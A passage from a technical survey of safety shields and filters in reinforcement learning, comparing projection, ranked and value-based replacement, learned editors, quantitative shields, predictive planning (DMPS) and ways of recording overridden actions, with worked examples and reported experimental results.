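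Designers can instead start from an objective they care about. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) tunes the controller, the barrier function and the weights in the distance measure together, so that the filtered system stays near its target and converges to it.

### Correcting an action before it needs an emergency stop

Projection can also work alongside a fixed fallback. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) start with a robot whose safety mechanism stops it whenever a collision becomes possible. This is safe, but the robot brakes abruptly and then takes time to start moving again.

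Each of the agent's actions lasts for several time steps, and the mechanism checks for danger at every one of them. An action can therefore begin safely and trigger an emergency stop halfway through. To prevent this, Thumm and colleagues check the entire action in advance, followed by a stop. If the check fails, they change the action before it begins, in one of two ways:

- *Proactive replacement* draws random actions until one passes.
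- *Proactive projection* draws a straight line from the robot's position to where the action would have taken it, and aims for the furthest point that the robot can reach along the line without a collision. If the resulting movement fails the check, it tries a nearer point.

If neither method finds an acceptable action within a set number of attempts, the robot executes a neutral action, such as not moving. The emergency stop remains available throughout, so neither method has to be perfect. The projection measures distance in physical space instead of between motor commands, which avoids some of the problems with units.

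In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a target near a moving person, the trained agent triggered an emergency stop in 2.5% of its steps. Replacement and projection each reduced this to about 0.25%. Projection slightly reduced performance, while replacement did not.

The result was different in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a small robot drives to goals among obstacles. Projection greatly reduced emergency stops in all four versions tested, but slightly lowered return. Random replacement reduced stops less because it often failed to find an action that passed the safety check. In tasks where random replacement also found a usable action, such as those with the robot arm, staying close to the proposed action brought no extra reward.

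## Letting the agent's ranking or learned values choose

Projection uses only the agent's proposed action and selects a safe action close to it. Many agents have also learned a value or a probability for every action, which the mechanism can use to find the agent's next-preferred action.

### Ranked replacement

In *ranked replacement*, the agent submits an ordered list of actions, and the mechanism executes the first safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed this as a less restrictive version of their shield. If the list contains no safe action, the shield picks one itself.

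Suppose the steering robot's agent values notch 0 at 9, hard left at 8 and notch +1 at 4, and lists them in that order. The mechanism skips notch 0 and executes hard left, which earns 8, without needing access to the values.

A short list can fail because neural networks often give similar values to similar actions. An agent that favours notch 0 might list 0, −1 and −2, all of which hit the obstacle, so the substitute is arbitrary again. An agent with only a few actions can avoid this by ranking all of them.

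In the 15 × 9 grid world described earlier, the only version to find the best path ranked three moves and received no penalty for unsafe ones. The robot could move north, south, east or west, so ranking three moves settled every choice, because if all three were unsafe, only the fourth was left.

The longer list may not account for all of the improvement. The three-entry version with penalties settled on a suboptimal path. A longer list also sped up learning, because the agent could update its values for up to four actions after an override, while a single proposal usually allowed two. The experiment does not separate the effect of faster learning from the effect of better substitutes.

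Ranking also removes the objection that a rule based on learned values keeps changing the agent's environment during training. The whole list counts as the agent's action, and the shield's response to a given list in a given state never changes, so Alshiekh and colleagues' convergence argument still holds. The argument requires only that the shield use fixed probabilities when it has to select an action itself.

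Some agents output probabilities instead of values. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) treats the agent's whole probability distribution as its proposal. One of its shields leaves the distribution unchanged if the distribution's risk is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable risk. Otherwise, the shield removes the unsafe actions and renormalises the rest, as masking does.

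However, probabilities are a weaker guide than values because how often the agent would take an action can differ from how much the action is worth. If training has pushed the probability of notch 0 to 99.9%, the agent rarely tries anything else, so the order of the remaining actions may mean little.

### The safe action with the highest value

A mechanism that can read the agent's Q-values does not need a list. *Value-based replacement* executes

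ψ(s) = the action b in V(s) with the highest Q̂(s, b),

where Q̂ is the agent's estimate of the Q-value. For an agent that ranks all its actions by value, this is the same rule as ranked replacement.

In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026), the safety check is learned too. A network predicts the risk of each action, and the controller takes the highest-valued action whose predicted risk is below a limit. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, regardless of value. Unlike errors in Q̂, errors in this risk prediction can cause accidents.

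Value-based replacement needs a Q that measures the task reward. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Q instead measures how far an action keeps the system from failure, so the action with the highest Q is the most cautious one.

### Values that leave out the overrides

An agent's values can be correct for the problem it trained on and still lead to a bad substitute. Suppose the robot's agent trained without a mechanism, in a simulator with no penalty for collisions, and correctly learned that notch 0 is worth 9 there. Braking earns 0 and leaves the robot where it is, so it can take notch 0 one step later. Braking is therefore worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in that simulator.

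Hard left is worth 8, so braking is the highest-valued safe action. This agent always proposes notch 0, so the robot brakes forever and earns 0, as in the earlier example. Ranked replacement fails the same way, because the agent would rank notch 0 first and braking second.

The value of 8.1 for braking is wrong because it was calculated as if the robot could take notch 0 next, which the mechanism will never allow. If the calculation includes only safe actions, braking is worth 7.2, and the mechanism correctly selects hard left.

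Once an agent has finished training, designers can instead estimate the values of π, the policy that the system actually executes. They measure or simulate the total reward that would follow each safe action if π resumed afterwards, then change the replacement rule to pick the action with the highest total. The new executed policy collects at least as much reward as π from every state, because each new substitute is worth at least as much as the old one if π resumes after it, and making the same change at later overrides cannot lower the total.

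In the steering example, if the mechanism always brakes, π earns 0 at the obstacle, so one brake followed by π is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, while hard left is worth 8. A single round of this procedure corrects the rule. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a related idea, starting from the agent's learned Q-values and simulating further steps with the shield active.

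### A direct test of replacement rules

Brorholt and colleagues compared value-based replacement with other rules in their car-following simulation. Their shield divides the states into small cells. A program simulates each action from a grid of starting points in each cell, then works backwards from the unsafe cells to find which actions to forbid.

Sampling can miss a rare outcome, so the evidence for safety is statistical. For another system, a bouncing ball, the program built a shield in 19 minutes, and no violation occurred in a million test runs. A method that rigorously bounds every possible outcome took 41 hours.

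To compare the rules, they trained an agent for 12,000 episodes without the shield, then added the shield and spent another 4,000 episodes optimising its choice among the safe actions. Besides the rules described earlier, they tested the agent's own preference, measured by its Q-values. The last column below shows how far each rule closed the cost gap between random replacement and an agent trained with the shield.

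| How the shield chose among safe actions | Cost (lower is better) | Overrides | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 11,371 | 13.50 | 0% |
| To minimise overrides | 11,791 | 11.43 | −9% |
| To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 | 14% |
| By the agent's Q-values | 11,493 | 14.55 | −3% |
| Agent trained with the shield | 6,912 | not applicable | 100% |

Following the agent's Q-values raised the cost by 1.1% and the number of overrides by 7.8%. (The paper reports the change in cost as −1.1%, but its own figures show an increase.) The 1.1% difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the agent's preferences helped.

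One possible reason is that the agent learned these Q-values without the shield, so they don't account for later overrides. The crash penalty in training was also only 10, while a run cost more than 10,000. The agent may therefore have overvalued positions close to the car ahead, which would also explain the extra overrides. The cost-minimising rule had the advantage of 4,000 episodes with the shield in place, and its cost was 6% lower than when following the agent's Q-values.

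Even that rule removed only 14% of the difference. One reason is that the shield rarely had more than one safe replacement to choose from. The car could accelerate, hold its speed or slow down. If holding its speed was unsafe, accelerating usually was too, which left only slowing down. The shield had two safe replacements mainly when the agent proposed accelerating and both other actions were safe.

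The study could not have tested the rules on its other four systems, because each had only two actions and so at most one substitute. These systems were a random walk with a fast and a slow step, the bouncing ball that the controller could hit or leave alone, a voltage converter, and an oil pump.

Another reason is that a replacement lasts for one step, and then the same agent chooses again. An agent that keeps trying to accelerate can soon undo the effect of a better replacement. Most of the lost return here probably came from the agent's own safe actions, which no replacement rule can change directly.

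Training with the shield changes all of the agent's decisions, including how it approaches states where the shield would intervene. In all five systems, agents trained with the shield did better than agents given it after training. The small effect of the replacement rule in this experiment is therefore weak evidence about systems with many different safe substitutes, such as the steering robot.

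### Values for actions the agent has rarely taken

Learned values that correctly include the overrides can still be inaccurate. An agent that nearly always drives straight has little experience of turning hard left, yet value-based replacement relies on its estimates for such rarely tried actions.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes the same problem in a network that estimates safety. The network learns from the actions of a cautious policy, which might never pick up a bag. Once in use, the filter evaluates the actions of a policy that does handle the bag, for example by dragging it along a table. The network's training included few such actions, so its estimates for them are unreliable.

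A short calculation limits the damage from one choice. Suppose every estimate is within e of the true value. Let b be the action with the highest estimate and b\* the one with the highest true value. Then

Q(s, b) ≥ Q̂(s, b) − e ≥ Q̂(s, b\*) − e ≥ Q(s, b\*) − 2e.

The chosen action is therefore at most 2e worse than the best one. In the steering example, hard left is worth 4 more than notch +1, so errors smaller than 2 cannot make the mechanism choose notch +1 over hard left.

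Braking is a closer competitor, with a true value of 7.2. Suppose the agent estimates hard left at 7.5 and braking at 7.7, so each estimate is off by 0.5. The mechanism then brakes. If the agent always proposes notch 0, the mechanism repeats this mistake at every step and the agent loses the entire return of 8. Repeated errors of size e can reduce the return by up to 2e/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

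While the agent is still learning, an estimate that is too low is harder to correct than one that is too high. If the mechanism executes an action because its estimate is too high, the agent sees the result and lowers the estimate. But the mechanism may never execute an action whose estimate is too low, so the agent may never get the evidence to raise it. For example, if the agent values hard left at 3, notch +1 at 4 and braking below 3, the mechanism can choose notch +1 at every override, and the agent won't learn that hard left is worth 8.

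Random replacement does not have this problem, because it eventually tries every safe action. A designer could use random substitutes for some overrides during training and switch to value-based replacement afterwards. The random choices reduce return somewhat at first, but they provide the experience that later choices depend on.

### A shield that adapts during training

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine value-based replacement with a shield that changes as the agent learns. They assume that designers know which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. The program does the following:

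1. It counts how often each action leads to each possible next state.
2. It turns these counts into estimated probabilities, usually as ranges that narrow as data arrive.
3. It allows an action if, with the most careful behaviour afterwards, the system would stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%.
4. If no action meets this standard, it allows those whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the best available.
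5. It executes the allowed action with the highest Q-value, and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes.

A cautious shield uses the worst-case probabilities in each range, and an optimistic shield uses the best-case ones. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the cautious shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it.

The agent also takes a random action that bypasses the shield on 5% of training steps. Without this exception, the shield could block an action because the program had too little data about it, and the agent would never collect the missing data. When the researchers restricted random actions to those the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. Because of the exception, the shield reduces accidents during training but does not prevent them all.

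One of the estimation methods can trap an agent that lacks data, because it starts with nine imaginary observations of every possible outcome. If an untried action has two possible outcomes and one is fatal, its estimated risk is 9/18, or 50%. The agent would need 162 safe tries to bring the estimate down to 9/180, or 5%. In a task that required walking around a predator, an agent using this method almost never left its starting area.

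In a task with checkpoints near a gravity well, the adaptive shield reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 99.2% to about 4%, but it also reduced the agent's reward from 30.35 to 8.27. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 at a similar level of risk. Much of the lost reward therefore came from not knowing which actions were safe, and no replacement rule could recover that part.

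A rule that picks the highest-valued allowed action will tend to take whatever risks the safety check allows. The same experiments show this in another environment, where the agent had to choose between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it might slip into danger. When the shield checked 75 or fewer steps ahead, the agent took the rewarding road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. When the shield checked at least 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road.

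Updating the shield can also make the agent's learned values out of date. In three environments, the reward fell after the first update because the agent had learned its values under a different shield. The reward recovered as the agent adapted. More frequent updates gave a higher reward in one environment and a much lower one in two others. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues did not compare value-based replacement with other rules, so their experiments do not show how much it contributed.

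### A learned editor

Searching for the highest-valued safe action is hard when actions are continuous. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, train a second policy to produce the substitute directly. In their method, SEditor, the first policy proposes an action that should earn a high reward, and the second, the editor, outputs a change to it. The system adds twice this change to the proposal and clips the result to the allowed range. If actions run from −1 to 1, the editor can therefore turn any proposal into any other action.

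The editor learns to maximise

−max(0, Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)) + λ · Q_c(s, a),

where â is the proposal, a is the edited action, and Q_c is the expected future safety score, which falls with every violation. The first term penalises the editor for lowering the task value, but does not reward it for raising the value above that of the proposal. The weight λ rises when violations exceed a target and falls when they are below it.

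In the steering robot example, where notch 0 is valued at 9, the value penalty is 1 for hard left and 5 for notch +1, so minimising it selects hard left. The usual penalty, squared distance, is 9 for hard left and 1 for notch +1, so minimising it selects notch +1, on the other side of the obstacle.

SEditor also avoids the problem of values that leave out the overrides. It learns its Q-values from the actions that the two policies produce together, so they reflect a future in which the editor remains active. The value of a rejected proposal can still be wrong, since the system rarely executes it. If the estimate is too high, the editor keeps searching for an action with a higher task value. If it is too low, the value penalty may disappear too soon, and the editor then optimizes only for safety.

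Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 12 Safety Gym tasks and two car-racing tasks, with a target of at most one violation per 2,000 steps. Their score is an agent's task performance divided by that of an agent trained without safety constraints, reduced if violations exceed the target. SEditor averaged 1.10, while the best of the other methods, a single policy with a network twice the usual size, averaged 0.67. With longer training on the Safety Gym tasks, the gap narrowed to 1.04 against 0.89.

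Another version, trained to penalise squared distance instead of lost value, did about as well in Safety Gym but much worse in racing, and it hardly improved during training on the track with obstacles. The editor's changes were mostly small in Safety Gym, where distance is a reasonable substitute for lost value. In the obstacle race, many were as large as possible.

In one race, the distance between the proposed and edited actions was a poor guide to how much value the edit lost. At one point, the proposed action was to steer left, and the editor changed it to steer right to avoid an obstacle. The two actions were far apart, but the edited one had no lower value. At another point, the car was at the edge of the track and about to miss its next reward, and a slight change in steering caused a large loss of value.

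SEditor has no verified safe actions and learns what is safe from its own violations, so it suits simulators better than real-world training. It also cannot simply edit the actions of an already trained agent, because the policy that proposes actions has to keep adapting to the editor.

Later work has used learned editing for other purposes. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Task-Specific Action Correction* (2024) keeps the same value penalty, but its second policy corrects actions to complete a task rather than to avoid harm. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) edits an existing driving policy according to estimates of whether the car is safe and can still recover. The original policy crashed or left the drivable area in 244 of 1,708 simulated scenarios. Editing fixed 117 of these but made 13 previously safe scenarios unsafe,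 so the total fell to 140.

### Weighing performance against interference

A *quantitative shield* does not need the agent's values. Like the traffic-light shield mentioned earlier, it weighs poor performance against interference with the controller. It minimises the long-run average of

λ · (cost of interference) + (1 − λ) · (cost of poor performance),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A designer who trusts the controller can choose a high λ, which makes changes expensive.

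Suppose five cars are waiting at a junction on the north–south road and three on the east–west road, and a green light lets two cars through per step. The performance penalty is the difference between the two queues, and each change to the controller's action adds a penalty of 1. If the controller proposes green for east–west, the queues become five and one, a difference of 4. If the shield gives north–south the green light instead, both queues become three. Looking only one step ahead and ignoring new arrivals, the shield should intervene if the weighted penalty for changing the action, λ, is less than the weighted performance penalty it avoids, 4(1 − λ). This holds when λ is below 0.8.

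Both settings of the lights are safe here, so the shield overrides an action only to improve performance. Overriding can help when a controller fails in a way its designers did not foresee. In one simulation, a learned controller left a main road on red indefinitely, and a quantitative shield got traffic moving again by changing only 20 commands. But intervening too readily can make traffic worse, because the shield uses a much simpler model than the controller.

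A program computes the shield for the long run by treating the situation as a game. At each step the controller proposes an action, the shield accepts or changes it, and chance determines which cars arrive. The program assumes that the controller always makes the worst proposals for the shield. It produces a table that gives an action for every combination of state and proposal, so the shield needs almost no computing time once it is running.

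This assumption protects against a faulty controller but leaves out what a good one would do next. For the steering robot, the worst controller proposes notch 0 forever, so a shield designed for it would choose notch +1 over braking. The shield would also choose notch +1 for the agent that proposed notch 0 only half the time, because its design does not rely on the agent proposing hard left on a later step. Braking earned more with that agent.

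## Planning the replacement several steps ahead

Value-based replacement relies on the agent's estimate of everything that follows an action. A mechanism with a model of the system can instead simulate the next few steps and use the estimate only for what comes after them. Banerjee and colleagues' *dynamic model predictive shielding* (DMPS) adds this planning to model predictive shielding, which normally executes the fallback policy's action whenever it rejects a proposal.

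### The search for a replacement

DMPS keeps the original safety check and changes only what happens after a proposal fails it:

1. A planner searches for the best sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ that leads only through recoverable states, those from which the fallback policy could bring the system safely to rest.
2. The system executes a₀ and discards the rest of the plan.
3. If the planner finds no acceptable plan, the system executes the fallback policy's action.

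The best plan is the one that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · Q̂(sₙ, aₙ), where s₁, …, sₙ must all be recoverable.

Here rᵢ is the simulated reward for taking aᵢ in state sᵢ, and Q̂ is the agent's learned Q-function. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of an obstacle with equally good routes on either side and a puddle beyond it on the right. The puddle reduces the reward but lies outside the planning distance. The planner still chooses the left route because Q̂ is lower for the states that lead to the puddle.

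Planning can also correct values that leave out the overrides. Value-based replacement made the steering robot brake forever when its agent had trained in a simulator where notch 0 was worth 9. With n = 2, a plan that puts off notch 0 until the end has to brake twice first, so it scores only 0.9² × 9 = 7.29. Hard left scores 8, and the planner picks it. With n = 1, braking once and then taking notch 0 would still win with 8.1, because the formula does not check the final action. (The researchers' program does check it, and then one step is enough in this example.)

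The program uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play Go. It draws ten random actions from the current state and keeps those that lead to recoverable states. It then repeatedly follows a promising or little-explored path through the tree, adds up to ten new actions at its end, and updates the scores along the path with the simulated rewards. After 100 extensions, it returns the path with the highest score.

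An acceptable plan always exists, because the fallback policy's next n actions pass only through recoverable states. But a search that draws actions at random can miss it, so the program needs step 3.

The first action of a plan must pass the same check as a proposed action, so Bastani's induction proof still applies. As with any value-based choice among verified actions, errors in Q̂ can reduce the return but do not affect safety.

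### How quickly the regret shrinks

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the recovery regret of DMPS shrinks at least as fast as γⁿ when the planner looks further ahead. Let B be the largest error in Q̂ at any state the system could reach in n steps. The simulation gives the first n rewards exactly, so a plan's score can be wrong only in its last term, by at most γⁿB. The score of the chosen plan may be too high by this amount, and the score of the truly best plan too low by the same amount. Therefore

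V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a₀) ≤ 2γⁿB.

The inequality holds at every override, so it also holds for the average.

With n = 0, the limit is 2B, the same as for value-based replacement. If the errors are 0.5, the limit is 1, so the mechanism could still brake instead of turning hard left, at a loss of 0.8. Planning three steps ahead lowers the limit to 0.9³ × 1 = 0.73, which is less than 0.8, so the mechanism can no longer make that mistake.

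The proof needs several assumptions:

- The model is deterministic and exactly right.
- The planner finds the best plan if it has unlimited time, and the theorem describes this ideal case.
- B is finite. Bounded rewards and a continuous Q̂ ensure this if the states and actions also lie within a closed, bounded region. If the system can travel without limit, a different set of conditions gives the slightly weaker rate n · γⁿ.
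- The truly best plan also passes only through recoverable states, as noted earlier.

For n = 5 and γ = 0.9, the factor γⁿ is 0.59, so planning five steps ahead reduces the limit by only 41%. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, true Q-values lie between −10 and 10. An untrained network with outputs in the same range could be wrong by 20, which makes the limit 2 × 0.59 × 20 = 23.6. No action can lose more than 20 anyway, so this limit guarantees nothing early in training. The planner would have to look seven steps ahead to bring the limit below 20, and 22 steps ahead to cut it to a tenth of its value without planning. With γ = 0.99, planning five steps ahead reduces the limit by only about 5%.

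Looking further ahead quickly increases the computation needed. With ten actions per state, each extra step makes the full tree about ten times larger and the limit 10% smaller. A full tree five steps deep has 111,110 states after the first, and the researchers' program explores about 1,000. If such a short, partial search helps, it must be mostly because Q̂ is reasonably accurate.

Both the theorem and recovery regret assume optimal behaviour after the replacement. But DMPS discards the plan after one action, and the agent then proposes another action.

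### Results on 13 tasks

Banerjee and colleagues compared DMPS, which planned five steps ahead, with ordinary model predictive shielding. They trained agents on 13 simulated tasks with five random seeds each. Five tasks had static surroundings. The other eight were four courses with moving obstacles, each run with two kinds of vehicle. In the hardest course, two thick circular walls rotated around the goal, and the vehicle had to get through a small opening in each.

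The table shows some results after training. The first vehicle could accelerate in any direction, and the second steered by driving its two wheels separately.

| Task | Return with DMPS | Return with fallback | Overrides per episode with DMPS | Overrides per episode with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacle on the route | 20.2 | −1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Underpowered car on a hill | 81.2 | 85.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
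| Moving obstacles, first vehicle | 13.2 | −1.3 | 9.3 | 144.1 |
| One gate, first vehicle | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Two thick gates, first vehicle | 13.0 | −0.9 | 24.2 | 239.8 |
| Moving obstacles, second vehicle | 7.4 | 6.3 | 105.2 | 144.9 |
| Two thick gates, second vehicle | 13.0 | 8.5 | 18.4 | 106.2 |

The paper reports an average of 24.7 overrides per episode with DMPS and 124.1 with the fallback across the eight moving tasks. However, its results for the individual tasks average 21.3 and 90.4, which fits the 76% reduction it gives elsewhere. By either set of averages, planning removed at least three quarters of the overrides.

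The improvement in return was much less consistent. The two methods tied on the single-gate task with the first vehicle, where the mechanism almost never intervened, and on two road tasks where it never intervened. With the second vehicle among moving obstacles, the difference of 1.1 was smaller than the variation between runs. DMPS did slightly worse on the hill.

On the tasks with fixed surroundings, neither trained agent needed any overrides. The large gap on the obstacle task and the small loss on the hill must therefore come from what the agents learned during training, or from chance. (Returns on the obstacle task varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.2 for DMPS.)

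Three methods that discourage violations without blocking them ended with negative returns on every task with moving obstacles. Because collisions were penalized, the agents learned to stay away from both the obstacles and the goal. On the fixed-obstacle task, however, two of these methods earned returns of 33.0 and 34.1, well above DMPS, while averaging 0.9 and 6.4 safety violations per episode.

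### Stuck outside the first gate

The clearest example of bad replacements preventing an agent from learning is the hardest course, where the return was −0.9. The agent kept trying to move the first vehicle into the outer opening, and each time the mechanism rejected the move and the fallback policy pushed the vehicle back outside.

Most of these agents still could not pass the first gate at the end of training. A few did, but the one example shown failed at the second. An agent that never reaches the goal never experiences the reward there or the last part of the route. More training often led to more overrides, because the agent explored less and headed more directly for the goal, and the wall blocked its way.

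The planner got vehicles through the first gate even early in training. Its choices were not always good, because Q̂ contained little information about the area inside. One vehicle spent a long time trying to cross the second gate, retreated and got stuck before it made it through. Such runs supplied the missing experience, which improved Q̂ and therefore the plans. The agent also learned from the actions the planner chose.

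### How far ahead to look

On the hardest course with the first vehicle, planning one step ahead led to much lower return and many more overrides than planning five. A one-step planner relies on Q̂ for everything after the next action, so it is close to value-based replacement. It probably failed because Q̂ was least reliable on the far side of the wall, where the agent had not yet been. Planning nine steps ahead sped up learning but led to the same final performance as planning five.

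A much simpler task may need only one step of prediction. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* tests its shield on small grids, where an agent trained on an open route and then found new obstacles blocking it. A fallback that stopped the agent left it in front of the obstacles forever. With a prediction horizon of zero, the agent was still looping after 30 steps, but with a horizon of one it found the new shortest route.

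With a prediction horizon of one step, paths were 6.2% longer than the best possible, averaged over several starting points. A horizon of two steps reduced this to 4.6% but raised computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per move. Some of the remaining excess came from random safe actions that the agent sometimes took to avoid getting trapped in a loop.

The fixed fallback did better in another test, where a closed gate blocked the shortest route until the third time step. The agent using the fallback stopped, so it was at the gate when it opened and took the best possible path. The predictive shield sent its agent on a detour, then turned it back when the gate opened, which made its paths about 6% longer than the best. The shield's model did not include the gate's timing. If the gate had stayed closed until step seven or later, the detour would have been the right choice.

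### The computing time

In DMPS, choosing a replacement took 0.4 seconds on average. In that time, the car near the cliff would travel 8 metres, almost a quarter of its distance to the edge. The program was unoptimised Python running on a single processor core, and Banerjee and colleagues expect a faster language and several cores to cut the time greatly. The amount of searching would still grow exponentially with depth, as they confirmed for depths from two to nine.

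Checking the plans adds to the computation, because the program has to determine whether the fallback policy could recover from each new state in the tree. This takes about 1,000 checks per override. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) warns that even ordinary model predictive shielding, which checks one proposal per step, can be too slow for real-time use if the fallback policy takes a long time to reach safety.

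DMPS limits computation in two ways. The planner runs only after the safety mechanism rejects a proposal, so an agent that learns to avoid overrides also avoids most of the planning. The search can also stop at any time. If it misses a deadline, the agent can use the fallback policy, which keeps it safe but earns a lower return.

Later systems save time by simulating many possibilities in parallel, although they do not all choose by return:

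- *Shield-Loco* (2026) is closest to DMPS. It checks where a walking robot plans to put its feet. If it predicts a violation, it searches for other footholds, starting from the original ones. The search weighs task reward and safety over the next few steps, and a learned value covers what follows. Training for this value uses simulated movements chosen by the search itself, so it should reflect how the robot moves when the filter intervenes.
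- *Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning* (2025) generates many routes and attaches fallback manoeuvres to several points on each. It rejects the unsafe combinations and executes the one with the lowest task cost.
- *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a handful of ready-made fallback policies instead of a large tree. It picks the safety constraint that leaves the most freedom of action, then makes the smallest correction that satisfies it. This takes milliseconds on average, and the researchers ran it on a wheeled robot among pedestrians. The final choice is still a projection, however, so it ignores return.
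- *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses its samples to judge the proposal. It simulates many action sequences from the state the proposal would lead to and looks for a safe one. If it finds none, the system follows a safe sequence stored earlier, whatever that sequence is worth.

Designers can also shift the work of planning ahead to training. Autenrieb and colleagues, for example, replaced a long plan with a learned estimate of later corrections. A network could in principle learn the value of good recovery plans in the same way.

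### When the model is uncertain

DMPS needs an exact, deterministic model, and Banerjee and colleagues leave random disturbances to future work. They expect that DMPS can be extended to handle such disturbances because others, including Li and Bastani, had already extended ordinary model predictive shielding in this way.

Uncertainty makes long plans harder to verify. The Dyna-Q paper describes an obstacle that can move one cell per step in any of four directions. After three steps it could be in any of 25 cells, which is more than half the area of the grids in the paper's experiments. A planner that must avoid all 25 cells may have few routes left, even though the obstacle will occupy only one of those cells.

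*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) addresses a system whose behaviour is unknown at first. The method learns a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The method allows an action if the fallback controller would very probably recover afterwards. Otherwise, it executes the fallback controller's action without planning.

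Goodall's method had some violations early in training, before its model was accurate, but none at the end. On two courses with awkwardly shaped obstacles, it scored 4.7 and 15.5, compared with 4.3 and 11.3 for DMPS and −0.7 and −1.1 for ordinary model predictive shielding. DMPS had the advantage of an exact model and no disturbances. On a task where a cart had to roll at a target speed while balancing a pole, DMPS scored 65.1 and Goodall's method 30.7. The results varied widely between runs, and the methods used different learning algorithms, so the comparison is weak evidence about planning itself.

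Combining the two approaches would be slow. One of Goodall's checks on the cart took about 0.7 seconds when it looked five steps ahead and 6.5 seconds for 100 steps. At 0.7 seconds each, the 1,000 checks in a DMPS search would take almost 12 minutes if run one after another. A simpler model can be much faster. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, 2026) uses a learned linear model and a barrier function that looks several steps ahead, with an allowance for model error. The method runs in real time and reduces violations but does not eliminate them.

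Planning also cannot make up for a weak fallback policy. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that these planners need a description of the safe states before they can plan. DMPS gets that description from the fallback policy. Goodall tested a simulated one-legged robot that earned one point per step for staying upright, plus a reward for hopping forward. The fallback controller could recover from so few states that the mechanism overrode every action. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and scored 1,000, all of it for staying upright, and DMPS scored the same.

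## What the agent learns from an overridden action

An agent that trains with a safety mechanism also learns from the actions the mechanism overrides. Suppose the agent proposes notch 0 and the robot steers to notch +1 instead. The learning algorithm receives a reward and a new state and has to credit them to one of the two actions. That choice affects whether the agent ever stops proposing notch 0.

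### Four ways to record an override

Learning algorithms store experience as records of a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. Krasowski and colleagues call such a record a *learning tuple* and distinguish four ways to fill it in after an override:

- *Credit the proposal.* The record contains the rejected action, together with the reward and next state that the executed action produced.
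- *Credit the proposal with a penalty.* The record is the same, except that the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward.
- *Credit the executed action.* The record contains the substitute, and the proposal leaves no trace.
- *Record both.* The algorithm stores a penalised record for the proposal and a second record for the executed action.

Suppose the agent currently values notch 0 at 9, hard left at 6 and notch +1 at 3. The mechanism always substitutes the nearest safe notch, +1, and the reward and next state that follow are together worth 4. The penalty, where there is one, is 2. We assume each Q-learning update moves an estimate halfway towards its target.

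| What the algorithm records | New estimate for notch 0 | New estimate for notch +1 | Next proposal at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal | 6.5 | 3 | notch 0 |
| The proposal with a penalty | 5.5 | 3 | hard left |
| The executed action | 9 | 3.5 | notch 0 |
| Both | 5.5 | 3.5 | hard left |

After one more override, an agent that credits the proposal lowers its estimate for notch 0 to 5.25 and then proposes hard left. If the agent credits only the executed action, its estimate for notch 0 stays at 9 because the robot never executes that action, so the agent keeps proposing it. Designers can avoid this by letting the agent consider only safe actions, as masking does, or by recording both the proposed and executed actions.

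The replacement rule affects how quickly the agent learns. If the mechanism brakes instead, the robot stays at the obstacle, where the agent still expects to earn 9 from notch 0. The target for notch 0 is then 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the estimate drops only to 8.55. The agent needs eight overrides before it prefers hard left, or three with the penalty.

Crediting the proposed action trains the agent as if notch 0 had the same effects as its substitute. The estimated value of notch 0 therefore settles at 4 under the nearest-notch rule and at the average value of the safe actions under a random rule.

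Goodall and Belardinelli use a stricter form of recording both in RECREG. They credit a rejected proposal with a return of zero, whatever happened next, and update the executed action as usual. In the example, the value of notch 0 would drop from 9 to 4.5. They criticise an earlier method, Recovery RL, for crediting the proposal with whatever its substitute earned. They argue that if the mechanism lets some unsafe actions through early in training, the agent can get stuck proposing unsafe actions that earned a high reward.

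Under standard conditions on the learning rate, the estimates also provably converge to the best values available under the mechanism's restrictions. The proof requires nonnegative rewards, so that no action can have a return below zero. If every safe action had a negative return, a credit of zero would make notch 0 look like the best choice.

### Which record worked best

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four records in their quadrotor task, using random replacement and projection. (Masked agents never propose an unsafe action, so the question does not arise for them.)

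Crediting the proposed action and adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides for both projection and replacement. These agents earned more reward than the average for agents trained without protection. A constant penalty was enough. Without a penalty, crediting the proposed action worked much worse for projection than for replacement.

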